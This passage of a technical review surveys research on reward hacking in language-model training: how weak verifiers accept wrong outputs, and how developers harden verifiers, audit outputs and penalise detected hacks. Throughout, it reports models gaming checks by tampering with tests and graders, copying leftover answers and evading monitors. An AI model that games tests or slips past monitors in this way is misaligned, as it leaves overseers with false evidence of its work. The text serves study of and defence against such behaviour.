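One bug made a web form crash when a user entered an enormous year. The model's patch stopped the crash by returning text that repeated the year, but the project's tests required "0-0-0". The model's specification distinguished only between valid and invalid dates, so it accepted both results, and the proof succeeded.

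### Which shortcuts a list has to cover

A defender of lists can reply that a list only needs to cover the shortcuts that a policy produces often enough for training to reinforce, and that the developer can extend it when new ones appear. For example, *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that judged them. The developers added one general check of the messages' style, which prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments.

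In the simplest model from Moya and colleagues, training favours whichever accepted output is already more common. This suggests that a short list might be enough if it bans every shortcut that is more common than the correct solution. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time, uses a common shortcut 15% of the time and a rare one 0.1% of the time. Without a ban, training increases the common shortcut's lead over the correct solution. Once the developer bans the common shortcut, correct solutions outnumber the rare one by 100 to 1, and training widens that gap.

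On a harder problem, the model might find the correct solution only 0.01% of the time. The rare shortcut is then ten times as likely as the correct solution, so banning the common shortcut would tend to lead the model to the rare one. By this reasoning, short lists work best on tasks that the model can already solve fairly often, although outputs that share weights can behave differently.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) discusses a related argument that training inherits its shortcuts from the original model. If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, the policy is

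π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the reference model uses a shortcut once for every 100 correct solutions, so does the trained model. A developer could draw up most of the list by sampling from the model before training, as Zhang did to predict which programming tasks would reward wrong code.

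Many developers depart from these conditions by omitting the penalty or updating the reference model during training. *Wrong the Same Way* contrasts this account with evidence that training amplifies shortcuts. In the Countdown experiment, for example, two models rarely cheated after fine-tuning but later cheated in most of their outputs. Sampling before training can therefore find the common shortcuts, but developers also have to watch for new ones during training. The model continues to earn reward for a new shortcut until somebody notices it and adds it to the list.

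### Learning only from failed checks

A set of tests or constraints resembles a list of known faults. Failing one is evidence of an error, while passing them all shows only that the output has none of the faults on the list. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose a method, NOPO, that learns only from the failures. They first measured how far each verdict could be trusted, using outputs from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B:

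| Benchmark and check | Failing outputs that are wrong | Passing outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, language model | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The 100% figures follow from the assumption that every correct output passes the tests and satisfies the constraints. Many answer checkers reject some correct answers, so a method that trusted their rejections would suppress those answers too.

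For each failing output y, NOPO reduces the loss

L = (2/β) log(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Δ compares the output's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference model, and β now controls how quickly the slope of the loss falls as the policy's probability drops. The slope is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and, with β = 1, falls to 0.18 when the policy is a tenth as likely as the reference model to produce the output. This keeps training from lowering the probability of the same failure indefinitely.

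NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of the group that passed. If one output in four passes, the weight is 0.25. If none pass, the weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. NOPO uses this rule because a failure shows what to avoid but not what to do instead, so suppressing every output in a group might only lead to new failures.

Training only on failing outputs can still favour errors that the verifier accepts. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so lowering the total for failing outputs raises the total for passing ones by the same amount. Without NOPO's two restraints, pushing down failures changes the weights in the same direction as pushing up passes, when averaged over everything the policy might sample. Any benefit from ignoring the passes must therefore come from the restraints or from the small size of real groups, in which GRPO reinforces whichever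 passing outputs it samples.

Xu, He and colleagues trained models with the incomplete checks and measured pass@16 by true correctness. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%, though GRPO did slightly better than NOPO on OlympiadBench. Because pass@16 needs only one correct attempt, these gains don't show whether the models produced fewer wrong outputs that the checks accept. If "return x" passes every test, NOPO never directly lowers its probability.

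## Hardening the verifier

Hardening a verifier means changing its check so that it rejects more wrong outputs while still accepting the correct ones. A list of forbidden cases leaves the original check unchanged. In the absolute-value task, adding a test at −1 hardens the verifier because "return x" no longer passes. The definition requires accepting correct outputs because otherwise a verifier that rejects everything would count as hardened.

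### Fuzzing before training

Software engineers *fuzz* a program by feeding it many odd inputs to see which ones it handles badly. Ray fuzzes verifiers with a script that takes a task with a known answer and generates particular kinds of wrong outputs, such as a response that mentions the right number but concludes with another. The script then gives each output to a loose verifier and a strict one. An output that only the loose verifier accepts points to a check missing from that verifier. The procedure runs on an ordinary computer because it doesn't involve training a model.

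Ray also added the checks one at a time and counted the wrong outputs that still passed:

| Task | Check added | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | none (takes the first number as the answer) | 100 of 120 (0.833) |
| Maths | the final answer must be marked | 28 of 120 (0.233) |
| Maths | final answers must not contradict each other | 28 of 120 (0.233) |
| Maths | tighter numerical tolerance | 0 of 120 |
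| Code | none (accepts printed text as a result) | 55 of 100 (0.55) |
| Code | the function must return the value | 26 of 100 (0.26) |
| Code | hidden tests | 0 of 100 |
| Code | correct function name, then a time limit | 0 of 100 |

The checks for contradictions, function names and running time removed nothing, partly because of the order in which Ray added them. Each step can only catch what the earlier ones missed.

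The zero applies only to the generated cases. These largely cover the same list of bugs as the strict verifiers, so a result near zero is unsurprising. The starting rates depend on which wrong outputs Ray chose to generate, so they aren't estimates of how often a model would fool the loose verifiers.

Reward feedback alone was enough to find the loopholes. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search over a fixed pool of answer templates found a loophole in the loose maths verifier within two queries. A small learning program trained on that verifier's rewards reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its outputs. However, the pool already contained exploits, which a language model would have to come up with itself.

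Stricter checks may also read fewer formats. Ray ran 100 maths outputs through Math-Verify and a checker based on SymPy, a computer algebra library:

| | Math-Verify | SymPy-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Outputs it could read | 90 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The ten errors are the unmarked answers discussed earlier, which are wrong only by Ray's stricter standard. Ray interprets the comparison as a trade-off between fewer errors and a wider range of formats. On these outputs, the SymPy-based checker accepted all 40 correct answers despite its narrower range, and everything it couldn't read was wrong. It could still reject correct answers in training if a model writes them in formats that Ray's set didn't include.

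A third program, which validates structured requests to software tools, accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Xin records crashes separately from rejections so that failures like this don't count as correct rejections.

### An attacker, a fixer and a solver

Fuzzing depends on someone thinking of the kinds of wrong output that a verifier might accept. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use language models to do this. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks. They told three frontier models to pass each task's verifier without solving the task, and didn't show them the verifier's code. At least one attempt succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model separated these hacks from honest solutions, and the team found no mistakes when they checked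 the first 49 hacked tasks by hand.

The number of hackable tasks is less certain than this suggests. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the team's released dataset of attempts, counts 331. A follow-up from October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), counts 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. All three papers report the same 3,632 successful hacks. The difference between 323 and 409 lies entirely in the Terminal Bench family, whose collections overlap, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers changed how they handled duplicates. Because the researchers told the models to cheat, all three counts measure how many tasks models can hack, not how often they would do so without instructions.

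Many of the tasks had several independent exploits. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display, and models found three ways to pass by faking different pieces of evidence that the display existed. Patching one of these exploits would leave the other two.

Zhong and colleagues patch verifiers in a loop. An attacker gets up to three attempts per round to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer studies the attack and edits the verifier to reject it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the attacker fails three times in a row or the rounds run out. The attacker can read the verifier's code, which helps it find flaws it would probably miss otherwise. Fixers working on different tasks also share patches to any grading code the tasks have in common.

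Gemini 3 Flash ran the loop, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacked the results without seeing the verifiers' code:

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits already published | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| The attacker's own ideas | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

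KernelBench tasks involve writing programs that run quickly on a graphics processor. The tasks share one grading program, so a patch found on one task can protect all of them. The team examined the final verifier for the task used in the evaluation and found that every defence in it had come from work on other tasks. The 77 Terminal Bench tasks vary much more and each have their own tests, so fewer patches carry over.

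Some tasks have no adequate patch. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment. The developer would have to give the verifier access to the underlying disk or drop the task.

### Over-tightening

A patch that blocks an exploit can also reject correct work. In the absolute-value task, a developer could stop "return x" by requiring the program to contain "abs", but this would also reject max(x, −x).

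Something similar happened on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save computing power. That solution didn't use PyTorch's standard method for loading custom graphics code, although the task's instructions demonstrate it. When a patch blocked the method, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the patch. The final verifier stopped every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every honest attempt. The team later showed the fixer the rejected honest attempts and had it relax two of the defences. Attacks still failed after this repair, which produced the 98% in the table.

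After five rounds, an earlier version of the verifier let through 5% of the published exploits and none of the attacker's own ideas, but it also rejected every honest attempt. Once relaxed, it let through 41% of the published exploits and 61% of the attacker's ideas. Its apparent security had come from rejecting almost everything, so a fall in successful attacks means little unless the pass rate for honest work is also known.

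On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a solver had tested every patch. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This caught fake solutions, but it also rejected solutions that used regularization, a common guard against overfitting. The drop in the pass rate doesn't fit Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the loop preserves honest performance. The real loss may be smaller, though, because they didn't check whether the passing solutions were correct, and the old verifier may have accepted some wrong ones.

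Test suites carry the same risk when a language model writes the new tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to repair 11 software-engineering tasks by having one model write tests to catch known wrong patches and a model-based judge read each test to decide whether it would work. The judge reported that 10 of the 11 tasks were fixed. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests and could confirm only one. Six of the other seven failed on the project's own correct solution, including one that expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them.

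Rajan responded by running every new test on the reference solution before the judge saw it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed (the 61.9% that Gupta and Joshi report). Discarding those tests left only 3 of the 11 tasks repaired, but asking the model to try again raised the number repaired to 9. A plain request for more tests worked as well as one that asked for different ideas.

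The nine repairs still need some caution, because a test can accept the one reference solution and reject other correct ones. HardTestGen reduces a related risk by using several human-written solutions. In Rajan's procedure, the judge also still reads a test to decide whether it would catch the wrong patch. Running the test on that patch would be more reliable.

A larger test suite isn't always a stricter version of the old one. In Zhang's experiment, the newer MBPP tests replaced the original tests, and for 313 of 378 tasks the two suites had no test in common. Some acceptable programs failed the newer tests because a test was faulty, used an input the task ruled out, assumed an unstated convention, or set too tight a time limit.

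Developers can test for over-tightening directly. Xin's rewrites of an answer should all pass if they preserve its meaning, and rewrites that change the meaning should fail. *Gaia2* does much the same for agents, altering a known correct sequence of actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict.

Zeng and colleagues tested such safeguards in a version of the loop that reviews each patch, replays stored honest solutions, and has a solver attempt the task from scratch. Claude Opus 5 passed 91.2% of its honest attempts on hardened Terminal Bench tasks with all three safeguards, compared with 71.2% with none. Removing only the replays reduced the rate to 87.6%, while removing only the solver made no measurable difference. However, the solver did catch a patch that accepted all 11 stored solutions to one task but rejected a new correct solution because it needed a file the patch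 had excluded.

### When no correct solution can pass

In the worst case, the verifier accepts no correct outputs. For example, a test might expect the absolute value of −3 to be −3. Blocking a model's exploits would then leave the model no way to pass, so the developer has to correct the test or discard the task.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for such conflicts before any model attempts the task. One language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification of the intended behaviour in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two versions. Lean then checks a proof of

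¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

which means that no program f satisfies both the specification and the tests. The specification is itself a program that Lean can run, so the proof only requires computing its results and comparing them with what the tests demand.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 software-engineering tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that took the majority of five verdicts. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

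| | SpecGuard | Model-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Task wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more of the conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that it rarely clears a broken task, because it returns no verdict when it can't connect the description to the tests. A developer who also set aside the tasks without a verdict would catch about 92% of the broken ones but lose about 24% of the sound ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts.

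Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard also proved 51.1% of the conflicts, the highest share for any model. Lean checks the logic of these proofs, but the Lean versions of the description and the tests may differ from the originals, so somebody still has to check the translation. In a manual audit of 60 successful proofs, 52 formalizations were faithful, two were weak and six were spurious.

The method did less well on 22 real conflicts from public software projects. It found nine and gave a proof for eight of those, but it wrongly cleared one and returned no verdict on the other 12. It also isn't designed to find weak tests, such as the absolute-value tests at 0, 3 and 5, because a correct program can satisfy them.

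In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team uses a filter that needs fewer resources, a model-based judge that looks for tasks whose instructions are unclear or don't match the tests. A model trained on the filtered tasks did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were more often faulty, so a developer who assumes they are merely difficult may waste a lot of training on them.

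### Whether hardening only moves the exploit

The KernelBench and Terminal Bench results suggest that patches can generalize, because a weaker model's defences reduced a stronger model's success. Zeng and colleagues tested this again with newer models. They first moved each verifier into a separate environment and copied over only the files it was meant to grade. GPT-5.6-Luna then ran up to 15 rounds of attacks and repairs. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts of each kind per task.

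| Stage | Attacker's own ideas | Published exploits | Attacker reads the verifier | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Verifier separated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

For attackers that can't see the verifier, this is a large improvement at an average cost of about $1.45 per task. But an attacker that could read the verifier still succeeded in most attempts and beat 71.6% of the hardened verifiers at least once. On a newly hardened set of KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with access to the verifier and in none without it. The earlier 0% on KernelBench may therefore only mean that the attackers couldn't find the remaining exploits without reading the code.

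In one bug-fixing task, the attacker began by replacing the tests. When the fixer protected them, the attacker interfered with the code that compared the results, and then with the fixer's replacement for that code. Later attacks made up answers for the known test cases or ended the run early. After the last repair, Opus 5 failed to exploit the verifier in all three attempts, even with access to it. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version the fixer had patched only once, after studying a batch of attacks. Although each patch moved the exploit, the repeated repairs still produced a much better verifier.

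How well a patch generalizes seems to depend on what it changes. Separating the verifier stops a model from tampering with it, and this step alone cut the success rate of published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3% without losing any honest passes. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without separation, 82.0% of those exploits still succeeded at the end. But separation hardly affected attackers that could read the verifier, since they could look for whatever it failed to check in the submitted files. The fixer had to find and repair these omissions one at a time, and such repairs are more likely to make the verifier reject correct work.

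Restricting access also worked well in Thaman (2026), *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks. As is common practice, the original setup left grading scripts and other revealing files where the agent could read them. Thaman restricted file access, protected the grading code, checked each step, and randomized intermediate results. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one case, a model had copied the answers from a leftover file, but it solved the task without cheating once the folder containing that file was gone.

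Thaman identified gaming with fixed rules based on known kinds of exploit, so a new kind could go unnoticed. Gaming was also more common on harder versions of the tasks, although the loopholes were the same. The rate for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening unless developers keep updating the checks as models improve. The Qwen Team argues for co-evolution for the same reason.

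The attacker-fixer loop can't harden a task that its solver is unable to do, because it keeps a patch only if the solver passes afterwards. Zhong and colleagues started with 100 Terminal Bench tasks and dropped those that their solver failed in four attempts, which left 77. The loop therefore doesn't protect the hardest tasks, where gaming the verifier would help a model most.

None of these attackers closely resembles a model in training. Such a model usually can't read the verifier, but it receives rewards for thousands of attempts, and Ray's search found exploits from rewards alone. It also isn't told to cheat. So no column of the table directly measures the risk during training, and Zeng and colleagues leave training experiments to future work.

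Existing training experiments give mixed results. Rewarding models through isomorphic verification prevented the label lists that method was designed to catch, and adding one style check stopped the gaming in *Gaia2*. In Zhang's experiment, stricter tests measured the model more accurately but barely improved it.

It is also unclear whether closing only the easy loopholes helps. The research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems partly to answer this, with 26 kinds of exploit and a secure verifier for comparison. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned the exploits so slowly in reinforcement learning that the team switched to fine-tuning on examples. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used the other 13 kinds in about 25% of cases without being asked to, and Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%. If reinforcement learning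 has the same effect on a model like GPT-OSS, a few easy loopholes left in the training tasks could teach it to look for the harder ones.

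## Evidence of correctness from outside the verifier

To harden a verifier, a developer needs to know something about the task, such as what a function should return at −1. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the information that training already produces can guarantee a reduction in accepted errors. They then design a correction that uses outside judgements on some of the accepted outputs.

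### One training record, three purposes

The proofs compare training runs that have the same verifier, prompts, initial policy and training procedure, and differ only in which outputs are correct. The *training record* contains every prompt, output and reward, the policy's weights and gradients at each step, and anything a program could compute from these, so poor logging can't explain the results. Its only evidence of correctness is the verifier's verdicts. Moya and colleagues again assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, so any output it rejects is wrong, but an output it accepts may be right or wrong.

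Suppose a policy writes two programs that pass the absolute-value tests at 0, 3 and 5. It writes "return abs(x)" in 40% of its outputs and "return x" in 20%, and the other 40% fail. The designer could have any of three purposes:

| What the designer wants | "return abs(x)" | "return x" | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right value for non-negative inputs only | correct | correct | 60% |
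| The absolute value of every input | correct | wrong | 40% |
| The input, unchanged | wrong | correct | 20% |

Two training runs with the same starting policy, verifier and random draws produce the same record, even if their designers want different things. Both runs sample the same first outputs, which receive the same rewards and lead to the same policy update. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

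Proposition 4.1 applies this to *detection*, where a monitor reads the record and raises an alarm if the policy produces accepted errors. If the designer cares only about non-negative inputs, there are no errors and the monitor should stay silent. If the designer wants absolute values, a third of the accepted outputs are wrong and the monitor should raise the alarm. But the record is the same in both cases, so the monitor does the same thing. Randomizing the monitor doesn't help, because a monitor that catches the errors 90% of the time would also raise a false alarm 90% of the time.

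Proposition 4.2 concerns *identification*. Suppose the developer already knows that some accepted outputs are wrong, which leaves only the last two purposes in the table. A monitor has to label "return x" as correct or wrong. It gives the same label under both purposes, and the label is wrong under one of them. If the monitor guesses, its error probabilities under the two purposes add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

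It may be possible to reduce errors without identifying each one, so Proposition 4.3 is about *control*. A controller reads the record and adds a correction to each update, aiming to make errors less likely without making correct outputs less likely. If the designer wants absolute values, the controller must lower the probability of "return x" without lowering that of "return abs(x)". If the designer wants the input unchanged, it must do the reverse. The controller makes the same correction in both cases, so it can't succeed in both.

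A KL penalty is a controller of this kind, since it depends only on the policy and the reference model. It does limit how much the error rate can rise. If training follows the exact gradient and starts at the reference model, the divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial acceptance rate and β is the penalty's coefficient. The probability of errors can then change by at most the square root of half that bound. In the example, a coefficient of 1 gives √(0.4/2), or about 0.45, so errors could still rise from 20% to about 65%. With a coefficient of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the limit is above 1 and has no effect, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

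### Knowledge that the record lacks

The propositions rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling of the accepted outputs, but a monitor can still succeed on some tasks. A monitor that always labels "return x" as wrong is right whenever the designer wants absolute values. Anyone who reads "absolute value" in the prompt and knows what the phrase means can dismiss the other two purposes. The prompt is part of the record, but knowledge of what it means comes from outside the record. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that additional knowledge of the task can exclude the alternatives their proofs depend on.

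The propositions follow almost directly from their premises, and a critic could object that they are nearly trivial, since no developer believes that every labelling is equally possible. They are still useful for judging remedies, because they show that a remedy has to add evidence of correctness from outside the verifier. Renaming the trains exposes label lists because the developer knows that names shouldn't matter. A language model that inspects a program uses what it has learned about code. Longer logs and closer study of the reward curve add no such evidence. A sudden jump in reward makes a developer suspicious only if the developer already has some idea of how fast legitimate learning should be.

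### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that uses *audits*, which reveal whether accepted outputs are really correct. Training the model to make the errors found by audits less probable can also make correct outputs less probable, because outputs share weights. *Projected audit correction* removes the part of the update that would change the total probability of accepted outputs. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so any probability that the remaining update takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

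Let g be the gradient of acceptance, which is the direction that ordinary training follows, and let h be the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. The corrected direction is

g − λh⊥, where h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

Here λ is the strength of the correction, and h⊥ is what remains of h after removing the part that lies along g. Suppose a model has just two weights, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1), so that h⊥ = (0, 1). The table shows how fast each probability changes, in arbitrary units:

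| Update | Direction | Errors | Correct outputs | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (2, 0) | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Correction without projection, λ = 1.5 | (0.5, −1.5) | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Correction with projection, λ = 3 | (2, −3) | −1 | +5 | +4 |

Theorem 5.1 states that errors become less likely, and correct outputs more likely, when λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than g·h. In the example, this means any λ above 2. The theorem also limits q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, at time t:

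q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is the maximum strength with which the verifier's rewards can push the policy towards errors, and κ measures how much the correction can achieve per unit of strength. If D is 0.8 and λκ is 2, the limit moves from the initial share towards 10%. Doubling λ would move it towards 5% instead.

These guarantees need strong assumptions. The audits must cover every accepted error that the policy can produce during training. Partial coverage can work if the audited errors change the weights in much the same direction as the others, but in a test with a small neural network, many errors remained at the end when the audits covered only a small fixed part of them. If the only way to reduce errors is to reduce acceptance, h⊥ is zero and the projection leaves no correction.

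The theorem also requires the verifier to accept every correct output. If it rejects some valid answers, as many answer checkers do, training may move the policy away from those answers faster than the correction increases the accepted ones, and total correctness can fall. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and audits that are never wrong. If an auditor mistook one style of correct answer for an error, the correction would suppress that style.

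### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if the rule turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, then 122112 becomes 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt includes a hint that ends correctly but contains a mistake earlier, so copying the hint earns the reward.

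The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending. They then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 outputs each, with five random seeds. The results are averages on new combinations of rules and digits:

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, every accepted output audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
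| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

After training, the acceptance rates are almost identical, although nearly all of the accepted outputs are wrong in one case and nearly all are right in the others. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted outputs took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The program gave each error it found four times the weight to make up for the errors it missed.

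Projection made learning faster. With full auditing, the model reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds with projection, compared with 65.6% without it. But by the end of training, the version without projection did slightly better at every level of auditing.

The experiment favoured the audits because the labels were exact, every accepted output had the same chance of an audit, and nearly all errors probably had one cause, copying the hint. Seventy-two audits would reveal much less about Python programs that are each wrong in a different way, like those in Zhang's experiment. Moya and colleagues also don't compare their correction with the simplest use of an audit, changing the reward of a known error to 0 and running GRPO as usual.

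### Mixing in an oracle

A developer with occasional access to an exact verifier can use it for whole training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic task by alternating between an exact verifier and one of their faulty ones. When the faulty verifier alone caused a plateau, using the exact verifier for one step in ten mostly restored normal learning, though more slowly. When the faulty verifier caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact verifier every second step. Over 500 steps of 256 outputs each, using the exact verifier for one step in ten takes 12,800 exact verdicts, and using it every second step takes 64,000.

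In most cases, the models kept the behaviour that triggered the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the training steps that used the oracle.

A developer who used an imperfect second verifier instead of the oracle would risk reinforcing that verifier's systematic errors, because by then it would provide all of the learning signal.

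### A separate check of intent

A developer can also keep the verifier in every step and require a second judge to approve each output. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang et al., 2025) does this for instructions with constraints that a program can check. One of its examples asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model can pass the check by returning "<<title>>" itself. The paper adds IntentCheck, which uses a language model to work out what the user wanted and judge whether the response provides it. The response earns the reward only if it passes both IntentCheck and the original verification.

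To measure gaming, they wrote instructions that tempt a model to take such shortcuts, and programs that detect when it does. They call these *trip wires* and keep them out of the reward so that training can't teach the model to avoid them. They report that IntentCheck reduced the gaming rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run where scripts alone determined the reward, the rate reached 65.7%. Adding a KL penalty without IntentCheck did not solve the problem, which fits Proposition 4.3. Like the Qwen Team's behaviour monitor, the trip wires detect only listed shortcuts, so 7.60% may be an underestimate.

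A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, despite a high gaming rate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 83.7%. IFEval also uses programs to check constraints, so some of the higher score may come from the shortcuts.

The main drawback is the compute needed to run the judge on every output. The judge for the 7-billion-parameter model had 32 billion parameters. Because a response has to pass both checks, a judge that accepts bad responses can't make the reward looser than it was before, but one that rejects good responses can deny them reward. When the judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, gaming still fell substantially, but the trained model's average on 12 general benchmarks dropped by 2.3 points. With the larger judge, the average rose by 0.2 points. The comparison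 doesn't isolate the effect of IntentCheck, because the same judge also assessed criteria such as writing style.

### Penalties for detected hacks

Outside evidence is easiest to get when a simple program can recognise the trace a hack leaves. In the Countdown game, a model can cheat only by editing the puzzle or the test, so comparing the files before and after reveals every cheat without an oracle. Khalifa and colleagues used this comparison to reduce the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Cheating still earned more reward than an honest failure, but the share of outputs that cheated fell below 20% while true accuracy kept improving. Larger penalties worked better. Strict instructions against changing the test also suppressed cheating, but true accuracy fell to zero.

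The best result came from using an oracle once, before reinforcement learning, to remove the o4-mini solutions that cheated. The model was then fine-tuned on the rest. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%. Filtering the examples works if the model learns the shortcut from them, but two other models in the study had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone. Comparing files also wouldn't expose "return x" or a list of labels.

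Wong, Engels and Nanda studied penalties when detection is uncertain in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems where its code could replace the function that runs the tests. The monitor was either a larger language model or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It judged every output, about 100,000 per run. With a simple penalty for flagged outputs, most of the ten runs for each monitor still ended in hacking.

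The researchers then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. The policy had learned to write outputs that the real monitors missed.

Even random errors by a monitor can make hacking worthwhile. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With these rewards, honest attempts earn more when their success rate is over twice the monitor's error rate. That threshold is 20% for this monitor and 60% for one that is right 70% of the time.

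By this calculation, penalties should work better on problems the model can often solve. Training on easier problems did reduce hacking, but it did so even without a monitor, when the model learned to hack in 60% of runs on the easiest set of problems and in every run on the hardest. The threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Small or rare penalties failed to stop hacking, while large ones could make satisfying the monitor the main goal of training. In the most severe set-up, 40% of runs ended with the model writing only wrong programs. Although the judges had looked about equally accurate on a fixed test set, training with a more capable one helped. Models solved 19.4% of problems after training with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

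Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors in two other environments. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it wrote biographies and could earn more reward by inventing facts. A stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems reduced the gaming rate by 23 percentage points on the medical questions and 86 on the biographies, compared with no monitor. An improved probe worked about as well on the medical questions but reduced gaming by only 9 points on the biographies, because it detected only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training.

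*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier comparison with similar coding and medical environments, reported more optimistic results. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented hacking without losing some performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful design of the training environment.
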